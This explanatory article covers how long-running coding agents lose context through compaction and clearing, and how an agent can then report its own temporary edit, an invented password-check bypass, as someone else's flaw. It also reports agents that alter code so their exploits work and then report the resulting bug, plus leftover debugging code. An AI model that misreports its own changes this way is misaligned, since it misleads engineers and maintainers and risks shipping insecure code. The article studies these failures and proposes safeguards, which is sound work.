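# Self-introduced bugs and lost context in long-running coding agents

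## How a coding agent can report its own change as a bug

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. Developers give these agents jobs that take hours, such as repairing a program, rewriting it in another programming language or searching it for security holes. During a job, the agent may change code only to investigate or test it, for example by adding a line that prints a value or disabling a password check so that a test can reach the pages behind the login. If the record of disabling the check later drops out of the text the model works from, the agent can find the check disabled, mistake this for an existing bug and report it.

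### The agent loop and the context window

The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies the tools, stores the history and selects the model's input at each step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness combines the user's request with its standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. That message may be short ("I added the file you asked for"), and Bolin notes that the main product is often the code the agent has written or edited on the user's machine.

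Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the agent might fix failing tests in six passes through a loop: it runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven use a plain loop of this kind as their main control structure. Every agent in the sample that lets the model choose its own actions can read, search, edit and execute code. An agent asked to look for bugs can therefore usually edit the code too, and may introduce new bugs when it does.

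The model keeps no memory between rounds. It has only the text that the harness sends, and that text must fit into the *context window*, the limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can take into account at one step. The history grows with every file the agent reads and every page of test output. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small repair in Codex. The agent reads one file, patches it and runs the tests, and the test output alone pushes the history past the point where the harness has to shorten it.

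A single large output can fill the context window even in a short job, though many short jobs stay far below the limit. The bug-fixing runs collected for a benchmark in *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 19 rounds and 8,800 tokens on average, while Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) lists a window of 1 million tokens. In a much longer job, Semenov and Dorofeev ran a single session through 89 tasks and 80 million tokens (*Beyond Compaction*, 2026). Security engineers at the internet company Cloudflare recall that their early code audits filled the window in about an hour (*Build your own vulnerability harness*, 2026). Harnesses tend to act before the window is full, because models reason less well as their input grows; Tirmazi and colleagues call the smaller usable limit the effective context window. The harness then either replaces the history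 with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model (*compaction*), or deletes selected old items without summarising them (*clearing*).

The code has a separate history, which programmers keep with a version-control program, usually Git. A *commit* is a saved copy of all the project's files at one moment. A *diff* shows the lines that differ between two versions, such as a commit and the one before it. The *baseline* is an untouched copy of the code from before the agent began.

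### Files persist and the conversation does not

For an agent to report its own change as a bug, three things have to happen in order:

1. The agent makes a *temporary change*, an edit that serves only to investigate or test and that it intends to undo.
2. The record of the change leaves the context, while the edit stays in the files.
3. The agent meets the effect of the edit and reports it as someone else's defect.

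A coding agent can report its own change as a bug when the change outlasts the explanation for it. An edit stays in the file until somebody reverses it, but the explanation is in the conversation, which the harness shortens whenever it grows too long.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of an agent's work is preserved in the files. They took successful runs on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, and stopped them a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. A model then continued with no history or summary, starting either from the original code or from the code the interrupted run had left. At the three-quarter mark, it finished 71.9% of the tasks from the partly repaired code and 15.6% from the original. Part of that gap arises because the model got only as many actions as the interrupted run had left, which gave it little time to start over. Even so, a model can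 evidently pick up much of an earlier run's work from the files alone.

Adding a summary of the lost history raised the 71.9% to 86.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to information that files cannot hold: earlier decisions, options the agent rejected, and steps still to do. A reminder such as "This edit is temporary, put the check back afterwards" is information of this kind. A successor inherits the disabled check along with the genuine repairs, and it cannot tell them apart from the code unless the agent wrote a comment.

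Some designs for saving space even start by removing records of edits. In Semenov and Dorofeev's scheme, the agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action, and when space runs short, the harness removes the oldest finished action first. They reason that an edit remains in the files even after its record is removed from the conversation, so the agent can recover the information by looking there. This works for a genuine repair but fails for a temporary change, because the file doesn't record that the agent meant to undo the edit.

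A bug in Claude Code showed that an agent can keep working after it loses the reasons for its earlier actions. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history, so that the model can see why it made each edit. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug made the clearing repeat on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent went on editing and running commands with less and less access to why it had chosen them. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. None of the complaints that Anthropic describes involves an agent reporting its own edit as a flaw, so the episode is evidence only for the second link.

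"Lost" here means lost to the model. Claude Code writes every message and tool result to a file on the user's disk and copies each file before editing it, so a person can usually reconstruct what happened. But that archive is not in the model's context unless something puts it back, and doing so at every step would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that for a session of 800,000 tokens, writing a fresh 100,000-token summary for a single question with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Most harnesses therefore carry the shortened history forward and leave the full one in storage.

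The reverse mismatch can also occur, when a file changes but the agent's context still holds the old contents. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes an agent that reads a shop's settings and finds free shipping on orders from 100 upwards. Something outside the agent's view then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that the order does not qualify, because the old figure is still in its context. Claude Code guards against this by adding a note when a file that the model read earlier changes on disk. The note helps the agent keep track of what the file now contains, but it does not replace a lost record of why the agent made an earlier change.

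### An invented example: the open login

The following case is invented. A company asks an agent to test a web service that sends out invoices, and to fix what it finds. Most pages lie behind a login, and the agent has no working password for the test accounts. At step 40 it edits the function that checks passwords. In the diff below, the line with a minus sign is the one it removed and the line with a plus sign is the one it put in:

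```diff
 def password_ok(user, password):
-    return matches_hash(password, user.password_hash)
+    return True
```

The function now accepts any password. The agent notes in its reasoning that it will restore the check after the tests. At step 120, the harness compacts the history because it has grown too long. At step 200, while trying out the login page, the agent types a wrong password and is logged in. It opens the file, sees the cause and reports a critical authentication flaw.

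| Step | In the files | In the context |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | `password_ok` always returns `True` | The original line, the edit, and the plan to restore the check |
| 120 | The same | A summary: the task, the pages tested so far, two bugs fixed. Nothing about the password check |
| 200 | The same | The summary, 80 newer steps, a successful login with a wrong password, and the function as it now reads |

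The files column does not change after step 40. Most of the agent's report is correct: the service does accept any password, a proof of concept (a runnable test that shows the flaw taking effect) would succeed, and "critical" is a fair rating. The report is wrong only in assuming that the flaw was there before the agent started work. Running the proof of concept on the agent's copy of the code won't reveal this error, because that copy already includes the agent's change.

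Even a more capable model could not work out the truth from the summary alone by reasoning harder. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, gives the general argument. Shortening a history *H* to *C*(*H*) discards information, so two different histories *H*₁ and *H*₂ can have the same shortened version, *C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂). Let *H*₁ be the history in which the agent opened the login at step 40, and *H*₂ one in which the login was already open when the agent received the code. If both shrink to the summary in the table, the model at step 200 sees the same text either way and cannot tell from it which history occurred.

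The agent has to look outside the summary for the answer, which is often easy to find. If it has access to Git, it can compare the file with the baseline in one command. By step 200, though, it has edited many files for good reasons, so a modified login file does not stand out in a list of changes. With no record of the bypass, the agent also has no particular reason to check whether its own change caused the bug.

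A summary can also keep a fact but omit its cause. "I disabled the password check for testing" might become "login accepts any password", and the agent would then treat its own bypass as an existing bug. *Slipstream* (2026) reproduces a coding run in which a summary made a similar error. The agent had finished editing one file and was supposed to leave another alone, but the summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere. Compaction isn't necessarily the cause of a false report that follows it, since a model can also overlook a record that is still in its context.

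### Three problems that look alike

In the invented example, the agent left a *forgotten temporary change* in the code. An ordinary mistake in code the agent meant to keep can produce a very similar report, and so can a finding the agent obtained by altering the code under test. These problems differ in what the agent intended, whether it lost any record, and who bears the consequences.

A forgotten temporary change did what the agent wanted at the time, but the agent never removed it. If nobody notices, the company ships a service that anyone can log into. Tests can miss the problem because logging in with the right password still works, and only a test that tries a wrong password fails. A reviewer can also miss it because one line reading `return True` is easy to overlook among several hundred. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes the usual situation at the end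 of a run, in which the tests pass, a reviewer looks over a compact diff, and the record may not show whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

If the agent does notice the open login and reports it, the report creates extra work in triage, where engineers decide which reports are real and how urgent they are. They may look for the release that introduced the flaw, ask whether attackers have used it and check customer accounts, even though the flaw never left the agent's copy. Teams that run agents at scale have little attention to spare for this. Cloudflare's system for validating security reports held 13,841 findings from 145 code repositories in June 2026, and the company considers sorting them at least as important as finding them. The agent's report is still somewhat useful, because the bypass is in the code the agent is about to hand over and someone has to remove it.

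An agent can also introduce a bug through an ordinary mistake, without forgetting anything. Suppose it rewrites the login function as part of its task and compares passwords in a way that accepts an empty one. The finished product is again insecure. A later report of the flaw is correct about the product and worth triaging, even if the agent wrongly blames an earlier programmer. A perfect record of temporary changes would not have helped, because the agent meant this change to be permanent.

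An agent can report a bug that it created by altering the code under test even when its whole history is intact. Cloudflare's engineers found that an agent will edit the source so that its exploit works and then report the resulting bug. In the login example, the agent opened the check for another purpose and lost the record of doing so. Here the edit is what makes the exploit succeed, and the agent may report the result a few steps later, so better summaries would not help. When agents audit open-source projects, these reports also affect the maintainers, the people responsible for the projects. A maintainer receives the report but not the altered copy, tries to reproduce a flaw that the published code never had, and may read the same sender's next report with less patience.

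## What compaction and clearing remove

In the invented login example, the agent's bypass leaves several traces in the conversation. When the agent opens the login file, the original line appears in a tool output. The agent then reasons that it will switch the check off for the tests and restore it afterwards. The edit is a tool call that contains the new line, and the harness returns a short confirmation. What the model can still see of this at step 200 depends on how the harness shortens the history. Deleting old reasoning removes the plan to restore the check but leaves the edit, while a summary may omit both.

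### How coding agents differ

In the source code of 13 open-source agents, Rombaut found seven ways of dealing with a history that outgrows the window:

| Strategy | Agents | What the model no longer sees |
|---|---|---|
| No shortening | mini-swe-agent | Nothing, but the run crashes when the window is full |
| Fixed rule | SWE-agent, DARS-Agent | Most tool outputs; SWE-agent keeps the first and the last few |
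| Separate histories for each stage | Prometheus, AutoCodeRover | In Prometheus, a stage's messages once the stage starts again |
| Token budget | Moatless Tools | Older items that do not fit, apart from short summaries of some |
| Summary at a token threshold | Aider, Codex CLI, OpenCode, OpenHands | Older history that the summary does not repeat |
| Summary followed by a check | Gemini CLI | The same, after an extra model call has looked for lost information |
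| Summary at the model's request | Cline | The same, at a moment the model can choose |

Agentless, the thirteenth agent, needs no strategy because each of its model calls stands alone.

SWE-agent's rule applies only to tool outputs, so the agent's own commands stay in the history. Suppose it keeps the first output and the last five. At step 200, the history would no longer contain the output that showed the original function, but it would still contain the command that changed `password_ok`, which is enough for the agent to recognise the bypass as its own work.

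Some designs discard edits together with their history. DARS-Agent explores several actions at a decision point. To move to another branch, it resets its working environment and replays the steps that lead there, which removes any temporary changes made on the abandoned branch. Prometheus clears a stage's messages before a retry. If the edited files stay in place, the retry starts with the edits but without the messages that explain them.

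Agents also differ in whether they keep the full history outside the model's view. Codex, Gemini CLI and SWE-agent keep it and build a shorter version for the model. OpenHands inserts a marker where it has condensed something and never deletes the original events. Aider overwrites its list of finished messages with the summary, so a person has less to consult afterwards.

### Summaries at a token threshold

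Summarisation is the main method in the most popular agents. AWS's *Compaction*, the documentation for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, describes one version:

1. The server counts the input tokens of each request and compares the total with a threshold, by default 150,000.
2. When a request exceeds the threshold, the model writes a summary of the conversation so far.
3. The server puts the summary in a block at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there.
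4. On later requests, the server drops everything that came before the block.

In the page's sample figures, the model reads 180,000 tokens and writes a summary of 3,500, about one-fiftieth the length. The default instruction is to include "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." Anthropic's software development kit comes with a longer prompt, which the company's *Context editing* prints in full. Under that prompt, the summary should cover the task, the files the agent created, modified or analysed, the agent's decisions and failed attempts, the next steps, and any promises to the user.

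Neither prompt includes an instruction to list edits that the agent still has to undo. A careful model could list "restore the password check" as a next step. But it could also list the login file among the modified files and the untested pages as the next steps. That summary would follow the prompt but leave out the bypass. Anthropic advises against this kind of compaction for tasks that need precise recall of early details or exact tracking of many variables.

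To compact a session, Codex sends the whole history to the model with a fixed prompt and continues from the summary it gets back. The summary replaces the agent's replies and the tool outputs, but the user's messages are kept word for word, according to *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (2026), a blog post on the tool's settings. Compaction can therefore remove the record of a temporary change, because the agent usually makes such changes on its own initiative and the user's messages don't mention them. The user's instruction to test the invoice service stays in full, but the agent's remark about opening the login survives only if the summary repeats it.

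The timing of a summary matters too. Rombaut distinguishes two modes in Codex:

- *Pre-turn compaction* runs before the agent starts on a new message from the user. It clears the standing context, such as project instructions, so that Codex can insert a fresh copy with the next message.
- *Mid-turn compaction* runs when the history reaches the limit while the agent is still using tools. Codex then inserts the standing context above the user's last message, where the model has learned in training to expect it.

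An agent that works for hours on one instruction receives no new messages, so its history shrinks through mid-turn compaction. Compaction can happen at any point, including between a temporary change and the step that would have undone it.

Right after compaction, Claude Code tries to restore some of the lost detail by rereading files from disk. According to Anthropic, it rereads up to five files the agent has worked with, choosing the most recently changed. For a file of more than 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. In the login example, the agent edited the login file at step 40. If it then changed five other files by step 120, Claude Code would leave the login file out. If Claude Code did reread the login file, the model would see `return True` with no explanation beside it and might report the flaw sooner.

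Other products keep the newest part of the conversation unchanged. *Compaction*, a manual page for the coding agent Kiro, describes a summary of the older history followed by the most recent messages word for word. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a newer mechanism in which the developer's program requests the summary itself and can also keep recent turns. Keeping recent messages preserves the record of a bypass from a few steps ago, but the record of one from 80 steps ago is lost unless the summary mentions it.

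Default thresholds vary widely. Codex's default depends on the model and can be changed by the user, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, and the blog post on its settings reports an upper limit of 90% of the window. Cursor, another coding agent, compacts at around 90% and does not let users change this, according to a reply in the company's forum thread *Auto-summarization triggers too late*. Docker's agent also uses 90%, as does Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, according to the institute's *Compaction*. In a window of 1 million tokens, a job that builds up 800,000 tokens of history finishes without compaction if the threshold is 90%, but goes through several compactions if it is 150,000 tokens.

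Someone running an agent can often read the summary and check whether it mentions the bypass. OpenAI offers developers a form of server-side compaction that prevents this, because it returns an encrypted item that only OpenAI's systems can interpret.

### Clearing old tool outputs and reasoning

Anthropic offers developers a form of clearing that deletes tool outputs once the input exceeds 100,000 tokens. The server removes the oldest outputs first, keeps the three most recent, and leaves a placeholder for each deleted one to show the model that an output was removed.

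By default, the tool calls themselves stay. When an agent edits a file, the call contains the new text, and the output is only a confirmation. The model in the login example would therefore keep the line it wrote but lose the file's earlier contents. A developer can also tell the server to delete the details of old calls, which removes the edit too. OpenCode combines both methods. It first replaces the text of tool outputs older than the latest 40,000 tokens with markers, and writes a summary only after that.

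Anthropic's rule clears reasoning by turn. A turn begins with a user message and includes every tool call the agent makes before the next user message. If a developer enables this clearing with its default settings, the server keeps the reasoning from the current turn and deletes the reasoning from all earlier turns. A long job on a single instruction is one turn, so the plan to restore the password check would survive. If the user asked at step 150 how the work was going, that message would start a new turn, and the server would delete the plan but leave the edit in place.

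### The Claude Code bug of March 2026

Anthropic's faulty release of 26 March 2026 accidentally removed reasoning in much this way. Anthropic's servers store the processed form of recent requests in a cache, so that the next request in a session costs less, and discard it after a period of inactivity. After an hour's break, the server had to process the whole history again anyway, so Anthropic meant to save money and time by shortening that one request.

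According to Anthropic, the bug caused the server to keep only the latest block of reasoning on every later request in the session. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the message started a new turn, and the agent lost even the reasoning behind its current work. The edits and commands stayed in the history, so an agent in a situation like the login example could still have seen that it had written `return True`, but not that it had planned to change the line back.

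The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Some users also reached their usage limits too soon. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because each deletion changed the stored text and forced the server to process the history again.

The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. Nobody noticed the bug partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. An unrelated experiment with message queues on the company's internal servers also made it hard to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later ran its review tool on the faulty code again, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the related code repositories,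 but Opus 4.6 did not.

The complaints are weak evidence of how much harm the loss of reasoning did, because until 7 April Claude Code also ran both models at a lower default reasoning effort, which made it seem less intelligent to users. Anthropic also gives no count of affected sessions.

### Why the summary alone cannot settle who opened the login

A model that works from a summary depends on what the summariser chose to keep before anyone knew which details would matter. *KVMem* argues that a history in which the agent opened the login (*H*₁) and one in which the login was already open (*H*₂) can leave the same summary.

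At step 200, the question is whether the agent opened the login itself. The right answer is yes for *H*₁ and no for *H*₂. Suppose the model answers yes with probability *p*. It reads the same text in both cases, so *p* is the same in both:

| True history | Right answer | Probability of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| *H*₁: the agent opened the login | Yes | 1 − *p* |
| *H*₂: the login was already open | No | *p* |

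The two error probabilities add up to 1, so the model is wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. It can only guess according to which history is more common. An agent whose job is to find bugs in other people's code has good reason to assume that a flaw was there before it arrived, but if it always assumes this, it will be wrong every time it introduced the flaw itself (*H*₁).

Some histories must share a summary because there are far more possible histories than short texts, but these two don't have to. One sentence of about a dozen words would distinguish them: "The agent disabled the password check at step 40 and must restore it." But it is hard for the summariser to pick this detail out of thousands that might turn out to matter.

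### How much a summary has to hold

*Context Compaction Theory*, by Tirmazi and colleagues, analyzes how long a summary must be to answer a given set of later questions. They model compaction as a game. An opponent first chooses a history of separate items, such as error messages, decisions and instructions. The compaction method then reduces the history to at most *B* bits. It receives a question only after this step and must answer from the shortened version. Its error is 1 minus the answer's quality score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

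The game has two forms. In the *selection game*, the method may only keep or discard items, as clearing does. In the *generation game*, it may write any text, as a summarising model does. Tirmazi and colleagues class Codex and Gemini CLI under generation, and Claude Code and OpenCode under both, because these two prune tool outputs as well as writing summaries.

Their main theorem links the generation game to a standard problem in computer science. Alice knows the history and Bob knows the question. Alice may send Bob a single message, without knowing what he will have to answer. The *one-way communication complexity* of the problem, *R*(*ε*), is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error at or below *ε*. If *B*\*(*ε*) is the length of the shortest summary that achieves the same error, then

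*B*\*(*ε*) = *R*(*ε*).

A rule for writing summaries is also a rule for writing Alice's message, and a rule for answering from a summary is also a rule for Bob to answer from that message. The two problems therefore have the same solutions with the same errors, so the minimum lengths of the summary and the message are equal. Existing results about messages apply directly to summaries.

Answering some questions requires almost the whole history. Tirmazi and colleagues describe an agent that notes which external packages a project uses. Later, the user asks whether any of them is on a list of packages with known vulnerabilities. The list could name any package, so a summary must identify every package in the project to guarantee a correct answer. Such a summary takes about as much space as the original notes.

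A list of temporary changes takes much less space. The number of bits needed to identify *N* lines out of *U* is log₂ of the number of ways to choose them. For 8 bypass lines in a project of 131,072 lines, this is 121 bits, or about 15 bytes. Plain English takes more room, but eight sentences fit easily into a summary of 3,500 tokens. When a summary omits a bypass, it is probably because the summariser did not treat it as something the agent would need later, rather than because space ran out.

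Another theorem shows that free text can take less space than keeping selected items. Suppose a history may contain any of *n* possible items, where *n* is a power of two, and the task is to record which ones it contains. A written checklist with one bit per item does this in *n* bits. A method that can only keep items needs log₂ *n* bits for each and must have room for all of them, so it needs *n* log₂ *n* bits. With 1,024 items, the checklist needs 1,024 bits and selection needs 10,240. However, selection keeps the surviving items exact, whereas a summarising model may get a fact wrong, and the theorem does not account for this advantage.

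The theorems establish how short a summary could be, but a real model may do much worse. Tirmazi and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's compaction service and Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses into the conversation, about 500,000 tokens, and told the model it would later have to say whether a given address was among them. After compaction, they asked about 200 addresses, half of them from the set, and they repeated the experiment with three random samples.

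The error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. With the full list in the context, the error rate was 2%, so the compaction caused the failure. The summaries contained descriptions of what the addresses had in common, such as imitating payment sites, and a statement that the model could not store them individually. They used slightly less than one bit per address, but a Bloom filter (a compact data structure for testing set membership) of the same size would have been wrong only about a third of the time.

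The experiment shows that a model can lose nearly all the details of a long list even when it is told in advance what the questions will be. It is a poor guide to how often a model forgets a single bypass, because one edit is far easier to keep than 15,000 addresses. But the summariser in a coding session isn't told that anyone will ask about the login.

The theory covers one compaction, but long jobs go through many. Each new summary draws only on the previous summary and the steps since then. If *H*₁ and *H*₂ have the same first summary and the same later steps, the second summariser receives identical text in both cases and cannot restore the difference between them. Codex keeps only the newest summary in the context, as *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026) explains, so a bypass mentioned in an earlier summary is lost as soon as a later one omits it.

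Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how quickly errors build up over many compactions. If, for example, a note had a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, independently of the others, it would have a 48% chance of surviving seven. Nobody has measured the actual chance, which surely depends on the note and the prompt. Codex warns its users after compaction that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

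### What the files and the diff still show

All of these arguments concern a model that works from the summary alone. Comparing the files with the baseline settles the login example:

| | *H*₁: the agent opened the login | *H*₂: the login was already open |
|---|---|---|
| Summary at step 200 | No mention of the password check | The same |
| Login file now | `return True` | `return True` |
| Login file in the baseline | `return matches_hash(...)` | `return True` |
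| Diff for the function | One line changed | Empty |

The current file looks the same under both histories, so reading it does not help. The diff shows which one occurred. It is usually available. Claude Code, for instance, can access a project's uncommitted changes and recent commits, according to Anthropic.

Access to the files may also partly explain why compaction does only moderate damage to ordinary coding work. The system described in *KVMem* stores the model's internal representation of old text and brings back the relevant parts when the model needs them. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved 48.4% with this system and 43.8% with compaction only. These scores count finished tasks, however, so a run could count as a success even if it included a false report about an existing flaw.

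## Recording temporary changes outside the conversation

Comparing the login file with the baseline shows who opened the login, but only if someone saved a baseline before the agent's first edit. The diff still doesn't show which changes the agent meant to undo. That information has to be stored where compaction can't remove it, such as in the Git history, the code itself or a notes file. For a job of a few hours, three simple measures cover a case like the open login: a saved starting point, a searchable marker in each temporary edit, and a short list of the edits still open. Separate working copies, switches and databases take more work and suit longer jobs or riskier changes.

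### A clean starting commit

The simplest baseline is a named commit from just before the run:

```
git status --short        # should print nothing
git tag agent-baseline
```

If the first command lists any files, somebody has uncommitted work in the project and should commit it before the agent starts. Otherwise the user's half-finished edits and the agent's edits will appear in the same diff. During the run, `git diff agent-baseline -- app/auth.py` shows what has changed in the login file since the start. A plain `git diff` omits changes the agent has already committed.

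The tag takes seconds to create, and a diff against it shows edits that nobody wrote down. The diff leaves out new files that the agent never added to Git, but `git status` lists them. An agent with full access to the repository could move or delete the tag, so it is safer to also keep the commit's hash outside the repository.

Claude Code takes its own snapshots, called checkpoints, before each user prompt, so a job that runs for hours on a single instruction has only one, from the start. Checkpoints cover edits the agent makes with Claude Code's editing tools. If the agent opened the login with a shell command, rewinding would not close it again. Checkpoints also miss most edits by subagents, the helpers a main agent starts. Claude Code deletes checkpoints after about 30 days by default, and Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history.

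### Separate copies and separate commits

An agent can run its experiments in a second copy of the project. The command `git worktree add ../invoices-experiment agent-baseline` creates a folder with the files from the baseline. The agent bypasses the login there and makes its repairs in the main folder. If it forgets to remove the bypass, the product is unaffected, and deleting the experiment folder removes it.

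The second copy needs its own installed packages and running server, and the agent has to copy each repair into it for testing. The agent can also confuse the two folders, or still find and report the open login on the experiment's server. If both copies use the same database, a change to the data affects both.

An option that takes less work is to give each experiment its own commit, with a message such as "TEMP-07: password check off for page tests". The message survives compaction, `git log --grep=TEMP-` lists all such commits, and `git revert` undoes one of them. This works only if the commit contains nothing else. If the agent stages its work with `git add -A`, Git includes every changed file, and a repair to the invoice totals can end up in the same commit as the bypass. Reverting that commit would then remove the repair too. If a team squashes the temporary commits before merging,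 it loses their separate messages.

### Markers in the code

A marker is a fixed string in a comment beside every temporary edit:

```python
def password_ok(user, password):
    return True  # TEMP-07
```

An agent that opens this file at step 200 sees that the edit is temporary, even if it had no other reason to check its own work. A search for `TEMP-` finds every marked edit in the project. This method fails if the agent omits the marker, or if a later edit rewrites the line and drops the comment. Some file formats, such as JSON, do not allow comments.

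Cursor's Debug Mode routinely makes temporary edits. *Introducing Debug Mode* (Slepak, 2025) describes how the agent forms several hypotheses about a bug and adds logging statements to test them. The agent removes these statements once the user marks the bug as fixed.

Soon after the release, a Cursor user found logging code still in their source files after its session had ended, and reported it in the forum thread *AI agent injects telemetry code into source files without consent*. Two files contained 11 blocks of the code, each marked by comments that began with `#region agent log`. The blocks tried to send data to an address on the user's machine and caused hundreds of connection errors in the browser. The user said the code had been committed because it looked like a legitimate change. Cursor's staff called the issue serious and advised the user to check recent changes for the marker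 and delete the blocks.

The thread does not establish that Debug Mode added the logging code, but the code had a field for a hypothesis number, which is consistent with Debug Mode. The marker made the leftover code easy to find once somebody looked, but did not remove it. If removal depends on the user marking the bug as fixed, the code may remain when a user closes the session without doing so.

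### A written list of open changes

A list has room for details that don't fit in a comment. An entry for the invented login example could look like this:

```
id:           TEMP-07
status:       open since 3 December 2026, 14:10 (step 40)
file:         app/auth.py, line 88, in password_ok
change:       always returns True; the original compares password hashes
purpose:      reach the pages behind the login; no test password available
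undo:         git apply -R ../run-notes/TEMP-07.patch
remove when:  the page tests are finished, and before any report about logins
check:        log in with a wrong password; the service must refuse
```

The undo command reverses a *patch*, a file that contains the diff for this one edit. It keeps repairs elsewhere in the login file, whereas restoring the whole file from the baseline would discard them. The command stops with an error if the lines no longer match the patch. The notes folder is outside the project so that the list and the patches do not end up in the product.

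The agent should write the entry before it makes the edit. If a crash or compaction comes between the two, the agent is at worst left with an entry for an edit that never happened, which it can correct by checking the file. If it makes the edit first, an interruption could leave a bypass with no explanation. Jarmak describes the same order for actions on outside systems, where a worker first records what it intends to do so that a replacement can find the pending action and resolve it.

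Keeping a list takes a few tool calls per experiment, and the list goes stale if the agent stops updating it. In *Everything the model forgets between sessions*, a developer's account of working with Claude Code, Leth (2026) observes that after a couple of weeks a deferred item looks the same as a forgotten one. He therefore dates every deferred item. He also automates his notes, because he would otherwise skip them after long, messy sessions, when notes are most useful. A harness that handles every call to the editing tool could similarly record the file, line and diff of each edit, and the agent would only have to add the purpose and the removal condition.

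Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a folder of notes that persists between conversations, where an agent could keep such a list. Anthropic's servers automatically add an instruction to read the folder before doing anything else and to assume that the context could be reset at any moment. For software projects that take several sessions, Anthropic recommends creating a progress log and a feature checklist in the first session. Each later session starts by reading these files and ends by updating the log. The pattern doesn't include a list of temporary changes, so a developer has to ask for one. Updating the log only at the end of a session would also be too late for a bypass added at step 40 if the context is compacted at step 120.

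An earlier Anthropic harness for building whole applications relied even more heavily on written notes. It cleared the context completely and started a new agent from a structured handoff, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it neared its context limit. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so Anthropic dropped the resets and went back to automatic compaction.

### How an agent with no history uses the entry

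Suppose that a fresh agent takes over the invoice job at step 200. The instruction to read the list belongs in the project's standing instructions, which Codex, for example, puts back after compaction. The agent could then proceed as follows:

1. It reads the list and sees that TEMP-07 is open.
2. It logs in with a wrong password. Before reporting this, it searches the list and the code for the login function and finds both the entry and the marker.
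3. It compares the current line with the entry. They match, so it treats the open login as a temporary change rather than an existing flaw.
4. If the page tests are still running, it leaves the bypass in place and holds back any report about logins. If they are finished, it runs the undo command and tries the wrong password again.
5. It closes the entry once the service refuses the wrong password.

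If the service still accepts the wrong password after the undo, there is a second flaw, which the bypass had been hiding.

The list and the code may disagree:

| List | Code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Marker present | The temporary change is still in force |
| Open | No marker | The agent undid the edit without closing the entry, or a later edit dropped the comment |
| Closed | Marker present | The undo failed, or the agent never ran it |
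| No entry | Marker present | The agent skipped the list |
| No entry | No marker | There is no temporary change, or the agent recorded it nowhere |

When the marker is missing, a comparison with the baseline shows whether the code still differs from the original.

### Switches that are off by default

The agent can also leave the original check in place and put the bypass behind an environment variable, a named setting that a program reads from the system it runs on:

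```python
def password_ok(user, password):
    if os.environ.get("SKIP_PASSWORD_CHECK") == "1":  # TEMP-07
        return True
    return matches_hash(password, user.password_hash)
```

If the agent forgets this edit, the product still refuses wrong passwords unless someone sets the variable. However, the security code still contains a dormant bypass, which anyone who can change the server's settings could activate. The bypass could also turn on by accident if the agent writes the setting into a configuration file that the company later copies to its live servers. The switch does not prevent a false report either, because the agent's own test server runs with the bypass on. At step 200 the agent would still get in with a wrong password, although it could now find the reason in the file.

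Sometimes the agent doesn't need a bypass. A test account with a known password would have given it access to the invoice pages. Cloudflare's security agents can request things they lack, such as a virtual machine or a configuration file, by writing to a shared wishlist. Once a human supplies the item, the system reruns the task. Cloudflare counted 25,472 wishlist entries across 128 repositories, so agents evidently run into missing resources often. An agent could request a test password in the same way.

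### Changes that no diff shows

Some temporary changes leave the repository untouched:

| Temporary change | Why Git misses it | What to save beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a test user an administrator in the database | The data is not in the repository | A copy of the database, or a command that restores the old value |
| The agent switches off a check in a local settings file | Many projects tell Git to ignore such files | A copy of the file |
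| The agent changes a setting in a running service | The setting may exist only in the service's memory | The old value, or a script that rebuilds the service |

One solution is to run the whole job in a disposable environment with its own database and delete the environment afterwards. This takes time to set up and is impossible if the agent has to work on a shared system, such as a company's test server. The written list may then be the only record of what the agent changed and why.

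### Saving the full transcript

A saved transcript can include changes the agent forgot to list, because the harness writes it automatically. In the login example, a search for `password_ok` would return the edit from step 40. If the harness also saves the model's reasoning, the search could also return the plan to restore the check. Storage is cheap, but search results can include long tool outputs that fill the context again. The transcript also contains any passwords or keys the agent saw.

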